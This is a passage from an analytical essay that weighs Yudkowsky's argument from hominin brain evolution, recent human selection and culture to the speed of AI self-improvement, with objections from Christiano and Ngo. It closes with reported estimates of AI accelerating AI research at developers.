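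González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, explains brain growth without male rivalry. His model follows females, whose genes control how much energy goes to the brain, the rest of the body and the ovarian follicles that determine fertility. Each female uses her skills to obtain energy, alone or in cooperation or competition with others. He reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species by changing the mix of these challenges, the returns to learning and the way partners' skills combine. In the run that ends with modern humans, the brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg.

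Only follicles directly affect fitness in the model. If a female's brain grew and her follicle count stayed the same, she would not have more offspring. Brains expand because genes that direct energy to the brain also lead to more follicles later in life. When that genetic link is set to zero, brain size does not evolve.

Thinking was still useful to these females, since their skills supplied the energy for reproduction. González-Forero's model assumes no direct selection on brains, because it makes fertility depend on follicles alone and holds survival constant. An earlier study he discusses concluded that selection on brain size must have driven the expansion, but it assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant. His result shows that brains can expand without direct selection on them. It also adds another unknown to the toy model, the strength of the genetic link between brains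 and fertility. If that link strengthened, brain growth could speed up even if selection did not strengthen.

The two models differ on social competition. González-Forero finds that arms races between rivals do not produce stable brains of human size, and that cooperation favours smaller brains because individuals can rely on their partners' skills. In his model, human-sized brains evolve only when the environment poses difficult challenges and the returns to learning diminish weakly. He suggests that accumulated culture could keep those returns high, since skilled individuals would still have more to learn from others. Learned skills raise the value of a larger brain in both models, so culture is a stronger reason than male rivalry to widen Yudkowsky's exception.

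### Evidence of recent selection

Yudkowsky also cites a genetic study that seems to show selection becoming much faster. Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, examined 3.9 million variable sites in the DNA of living people. When a variant spreads quickly, a long stretch of neighbouring DNA spreads with it, because the reshuffling of chromosomes in each generation has had little time to break it up. The researchers found from 2,300 to 3,000 or more variants with this pattern in each of three samples, from Africa, Europe and Asia.

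Hawks explains how this led to an estimate of a hundredfold acceleration. The recent European rate implied about one adaptive change every two years. Humans and chimpanzees are separated by about 12 million years of evolution, 6 million on each side, so at that rate they would have accumulated 6 million adaptive differences. Their proteins have only about 40,000 amino acid differences, and perhaps a third of those resulted from selection. Even allowing for changes elsewhere in the genome, the recent rate had to be about 100 times the long-term one.

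That figure cannot be used as m in the toy model. It counts all kinds of adaptive changes, many of them related to disease and diet, and covers only the last 40,000 years. Hawks and colleagues attribute the acceleration to population growth and new ways of life. Population growth increases the number of useful mutations without making each one more useful. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about lactose tolerance, skin colour and wheat, and adds that even a hundredfold acceleration would not allow the returns on each mutation to have fallen far. His argument, too, is about fitness returns.

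Ancient DNA gives a more direct view, because researchers can track how common variants were over time. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had pushed a variant steadily in one direction, mostly within the last 10,000 years, with a median strength of 0.86%. Such selection accounted for only about 2% of all the change in variant frequencies. About a third of the cases are consistent with a new mutation that selection has favoured ever since it arose.

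*Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) found only 31 clear signals of selection among 7,244 people from five world regions, largely because it used a stricter threshold. Both teams found that the strength of selection on particular variants changed over time, so it isn't safe to assume constant pressure even over a few thousand years.

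The evidence on cognition comes from polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants on a trait. Akbari and colleagues found that the score that predicts intelligence-test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with most of the rise occurring more than about 2,000 years ago. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports a rise in a general cognition score among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, but no change in a score based on fast-evolving stretches of DNA linked to language. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on dyslexia-linked variants in the past 15,000 years.

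Migration can easily produce a false trend in such scores. For example, *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024) attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry rather than selection. When Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry, their apparent trend in height disappeared, but the trend in the intelligence score remained. A related trend in the score for years of schooling also appeared when they used variant effects measured in East Asians and, more weakly, when they used effects measured within families.

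It is harder to say what selection was favouring. The variants that raise the intelligence score overlap heavily with those that lower body fat and the risk of diabetes. Akbari and colleagues could not separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest, and found no selection on variants linked to brain volume. Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, warns that scores built from data on living people may predict poorly in ancient populations, whose variants occurred in different combinations. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter.

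The result still helps in judging Yudkowsky's formulas. The trends in the scores for intelligence, income and schooling vanished only after Akbari and colleagues removed between 449 and 1,056 locations in the genome from the calculation. They think most variants that affect brain traits are under selection too weak to detect one by one. If earlier selection on thinking worked the same way, the fate of a single mutation with a 3% advantage is a poor guide to that selection.

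However, these scores cannot show whether cognitive returns diminished, because each variant has a fixed weight, estimated in people alive today, and an extra copy always adds the same amount to the score. The samples are also far too recent. *Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* examined stretches of DNA that stayed almost unchanged in other vertebrates but changed quickly in the human line. Only 8% of those changes were missing from Neanderthals and Denisovans, so most were probably in place before the lineages separated. The geneticist David Reich, the senior author of Akbari's study, told the Broad Institute that the most important period in human evolution was 1 to 2 million years ago, and that ancient DNA cannot reach it.

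## What does human evolution say about how fast AI could improve?

Hominin brains were improved by natural selection, not by hominins themselves. To apply the hominin record to AI, Yudkowsky assumes that each improvement is as difficult as it was in evolution, but replaces natural selection with the AI's own research ability. He calls this "folding in" the curve.

He expects one of two outcomes. A mind will stall without outside help if the improvements it can find are trivial compared with those evolution accumulated over millions of years. A more capable mind will improve itself, get better at doing so, and improve faster and faster. Some minds in between would make slow, steady progress, but he thinks this range may be narrow and that any mind in it would be moving towards rapid improvement.

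We can extend the earlier toy model, in which intelligence I is proportional to S^a, to see what this step requires. Let S now be all the improvement work done so far, and suppose a mind adds to S at a rate proportional to I^b. Then dS/dt is proportional to S^(ab). If ab = 1, S doubles at regular intervals. If ab = 1/2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and if ab = 3/2, about 0.7 times as long. Improvement never stops completely in this model, because that would require weak minds to find no useful improvements at all.

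This calculation is not in Yudkowsky's paper. Hominin evolution provides evidence about a, the returns on improvement work, but not about b, which measures how much more research a smarter mind gets done, because no hominin worked on brain design. Constant returns (a = 1) produce steady doubling only if research output rises in proportion to intelligence.

The fossils also don't show how long the first doubling would take. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that a particular AI might need centuries to reach superintelligence, though he expects a faster project to overtake it. He expects speed because selection is such a poor way to design things. He asks readers to imagine that every 2% improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread, and had only a 4% chance of spreading at all.

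### Is engineering easier than evolution?

Applying a curve from biology to AI assumes that engineers find each improvement no harder than evolution did. Yudkowsky defends this assumption in section 3.7 of his paper. Natural selection needs each intermediate stage to be useful, so it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel (one exception is ATP synthase, a molecular machine that supplies cells with energy). An engineer can picture a finished wheel and work towards it. Evolution has a long head start, but Yudkowsky expects foresight to get past obstacles that stop blind trial and error, rather than the reverse.

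He then imagines engineers taking 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level. This would astonish him, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *H. erectus* and less than two million more to reach *H. sapiens*.

However, an upper limit on the difficulty of each step doesn't show how difficulty changes from one step to the next. Engineers could find every step easier than evolution did and still find the last step the hardest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evolution needed 1,000 units of work to reach *H. erectus* and 10 more to reach *H. sapiens*, while engineers need 1 unit and then 9. Both steps are easier for the engineers, but the second takes them nine times as much work as the first.

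Yudkowsky raises this possibility himself but thinks it improbable, because no observation suggests such an irregular pattern. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, so he compares human intelligence to icing on a chimpanzee cake and argues that engineers who could build the cake should be able to manage the icing. If the 80-and-90-year history did happen, he writes in a footnote, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *H. erectus* without building anything like it, much as chess programs beat people without thinking as people do.

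AI has developed more like the case in the footnote. Language models learn from human writing, and developers did not first build a system with the abilities of *H. erectus*. These models gain abilities in a very different order from hominins, so the relative length of two intervals in the fossil record is a weak guide to the relative length of two stages of AI engineering.

The record also ends at the human level, while much of the dispute is about what happens beyond it. Yudkowsky replies that he knows of no reason for improvement to become much harder at that point. People do science with brains that evolved for other tasks, and most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so he sees plenty of room for better designs. This is a good reason to think better minds are possible, but it is little evidence of how much work they would take to build.

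### Could luck hide the difficulty?

Evolving intelligence may have been harder than it looks, because only planets where it evolved have anyone to observe it. In section 3.8 Yudkowsky draws on an analysis by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and illustrates this with an example in which people have five hours to pick five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours to pick on average and others a hundred, so nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed spend roughly 50 minutes on each lock, whether it takes ten hours on average or a hundred.

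This happens because a very hard lock is about as likely to open in the first hour as in the second. Making it ten times harder cuts the number of people who succeed to about a tenth, but hardly changes how long the successful ones take. Their times are therefore almost no help in working out which locks were hardest.

A very improbable evolutionary step, or "hard step", should usually have taken a substantial share of Earth's history. For example, if five such steps had to fit into five billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than five million years would be about 0.5%. Yudkowsky puts the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* at about five million years and concludes that it is unlikely to contain a hard step. For the roughly 50 million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans, the same calculation gives about 5%, which fits his judgement that a hard step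 there is improbable but not quite impossible.

An extremely unlikely step could still have occurred earlier, perhaps between spiders and lizards. Yudkowsky doubts that it would stop engineers permanently, since a step that took evolution an enormous number of attempts might be easy for a designer with foresight. His argument makes extreme luck between ape and human an unlikely explanation for the record, but we can't tell from it how strong selection was during that time.

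### Was evolution selecting for something else?

In 2018 Christiano made an influential objection to treating the rise of humans as a preview of AI. He argued that evolution selected the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans for having offspring, not for skill at technology, science or culture, and for most of that history those skills brought few extra offspring. Once they became valuable, selection favored them and they grew from almost nothing. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage. If even a modest ability to learn from others makes a system more useful, someone will add it early, so the systems that come just before very powerful ones should already be quite capable.

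Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered the analogy of a student who, after years of studying physics, takes up abstract algebra to understand physics better and learns the algebra quickly. Someone who measured only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, even though the student had been making steady progress in physics.

In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the 2013 paper had put bounds on the curve. Whatever evolution was selecting for, hominin brains improved, and by the paper's reasoning the improvements cannot have become vastly harder along the way. This counters a claim that returns fell steeply, but it is a weaker reply to Christiano, who was disputing that AI progress would be as abrupt as human progress. Christiano's point about what selection favoured also resembles Yudkowsky's concession that selection on brains had intensified.

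In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo assessed Christiano's objection by asking two questions. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Christiano's objection seems to need both, and the chance of both is only 15% if they are independent. A reader pointed this out and asked why Ngo had become only slightly more confident in a very fast takeoff, meaning a very fast rise in AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Ngo answered that he was unsure the two questions captured what mattered.

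He considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. The most likely, at 45%, was that evolution had missed an opportunity. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and the speaker may lie, so individuals may gain little from the first small improvements. He gave a 40% chance that culture is not very useful until a species has other skills, and a 15% chance that cultural skills are too complex to evolve easily.

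The 40% explanation could produce a jump even under steady selection. Ngo's example, based on work by Lewis and Laland, concerns how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) individuals before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 individuals at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture far more valuable. A reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group retains might still rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that this was a good point.

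On the other question, Ngo doubted that AI developers are as thorough as Christiano's argument requires. The field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limits. If computing power grows while researchers overlook a good idea, the idea may bring a larger jump when somebody tries it. Ngo expected Christiano to reply that sudden jumps have been rare in other technologies, but thought AI might be different because training, rather than human design, determines most of the details of how a system works.

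### Steady returns and sudden jumps

The claim that returns do not diminish neither implies nor follows from the claim that ability jumps suddenly, though people often merge the two. When ab = 1 in the model above, ability doubles repeatedly without ever jumping. Ability can also jump while returns are diminishing. For example, each improvement in copying might take more selection than the last, until one of them lets a group gain skills faster than it loses them.

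Section 3.6 of Yudkowsky's paper is about diminishing returns. Christiano's objection is about sudden jumps, so he could accept everything in that section and still expect AI to improve smoothly. Smooth improvement can also be fast, and Ngo noted that even Christiano's gradual takeoff was much faster than any mainstream view.

### Did culture make the difference?

In section 3.2, Yudkowsky sets out another objection, that individual intelligence explains little of human success. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but there are far more people, and they can pass on what they learn. He compares this to a portfolio that returned 20% last year, where the more of the return came from shares, the less can have come from bonds. Similarly, the more of human success came from population or writing, the less can have come from better brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge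 was a threshold that humans crossed once, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to what further gains in intelligence would bring.

It is hard to tell how much intelligence and culture each contributed, because culture depends on intelligence. In a debate Yudkowsky imagines, one side points out that chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans have gained most of the benefits of sharing knowledge. AIs could copy themselves and transfer complete skills, so humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold.

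He then considers the reply that the first 1% of sharing could matter most. Suppose a civilisation's achievements depend on its largest pool of shared thinking. A thousand people who each share 1% of their thinking have a pool equal to ten minds, which is larger than the single mind each person has among a hundred million who share nothing. But if those hundred million begin to share 1%, their pool equals a million minds, more than the thousand would have even if they shared everything. In response, he asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did if most of the benefit came at the start.

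Yudkowsky accepts that hominins crossed such thresholds, but he doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed all the important ones, especially since people cannot rewrite their own source code or expand onto new hardware. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks no large gains remain.

The argument from evolution relies on the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that selection produced large gains in thinking. The more of that gap culture explains, the smaller those gains were and the weaker the argument. The hominin record cannot show whether further thresholds exist or how much work it would take to cross them. Language models also start with much of humanity's written knowledge, so they cannot repeat the gain hominins made when they began to accumulate knowledge, although they might share new knowledge far better than people do.

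### Measuring AI research directly

Yudkowsky turned to evolution partly because nobody could observe AI improving AI. By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research at the companies that build them that evaluators could estimate the effect.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one such estimate. METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is a leading AI developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

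The main measurement is an index of model capabilities, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

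By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the laboratory's own AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

About a month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. That is much less than the machine Good imagined could do, and it may not speed up the whole process much. For example, if AI does a fifth of the work three times as fast, the whole project goes only about 15% faster.

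None of these figures measures returns in Yudkowsky's sense. METR's main result is a rate of progress over time, like the growth of brain volume per million years. Calculating a return would require dividing it by the growth in research effort, including the work that AI does. If effort quadrupled while progress doubled, each unit of effort achieved half as much as before. Like any other scale of intelligence, the index also lacks a natural unit.

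One of METR's findings comes closer to the question about returns. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders cannot check this finding properly. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

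The evidence is more relevant to the step from evolution to self-improvement. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up the research that improves AI, which is the feedback Yudkowsky described. But his two outcomes concern a mind without outside help, and human researchers still help improve Anthropic's models. A doubling of speed while people remain involved is closer to the gradual build-up Christiano expected, but progress could accelerate more sharply once AI no longer needs them.
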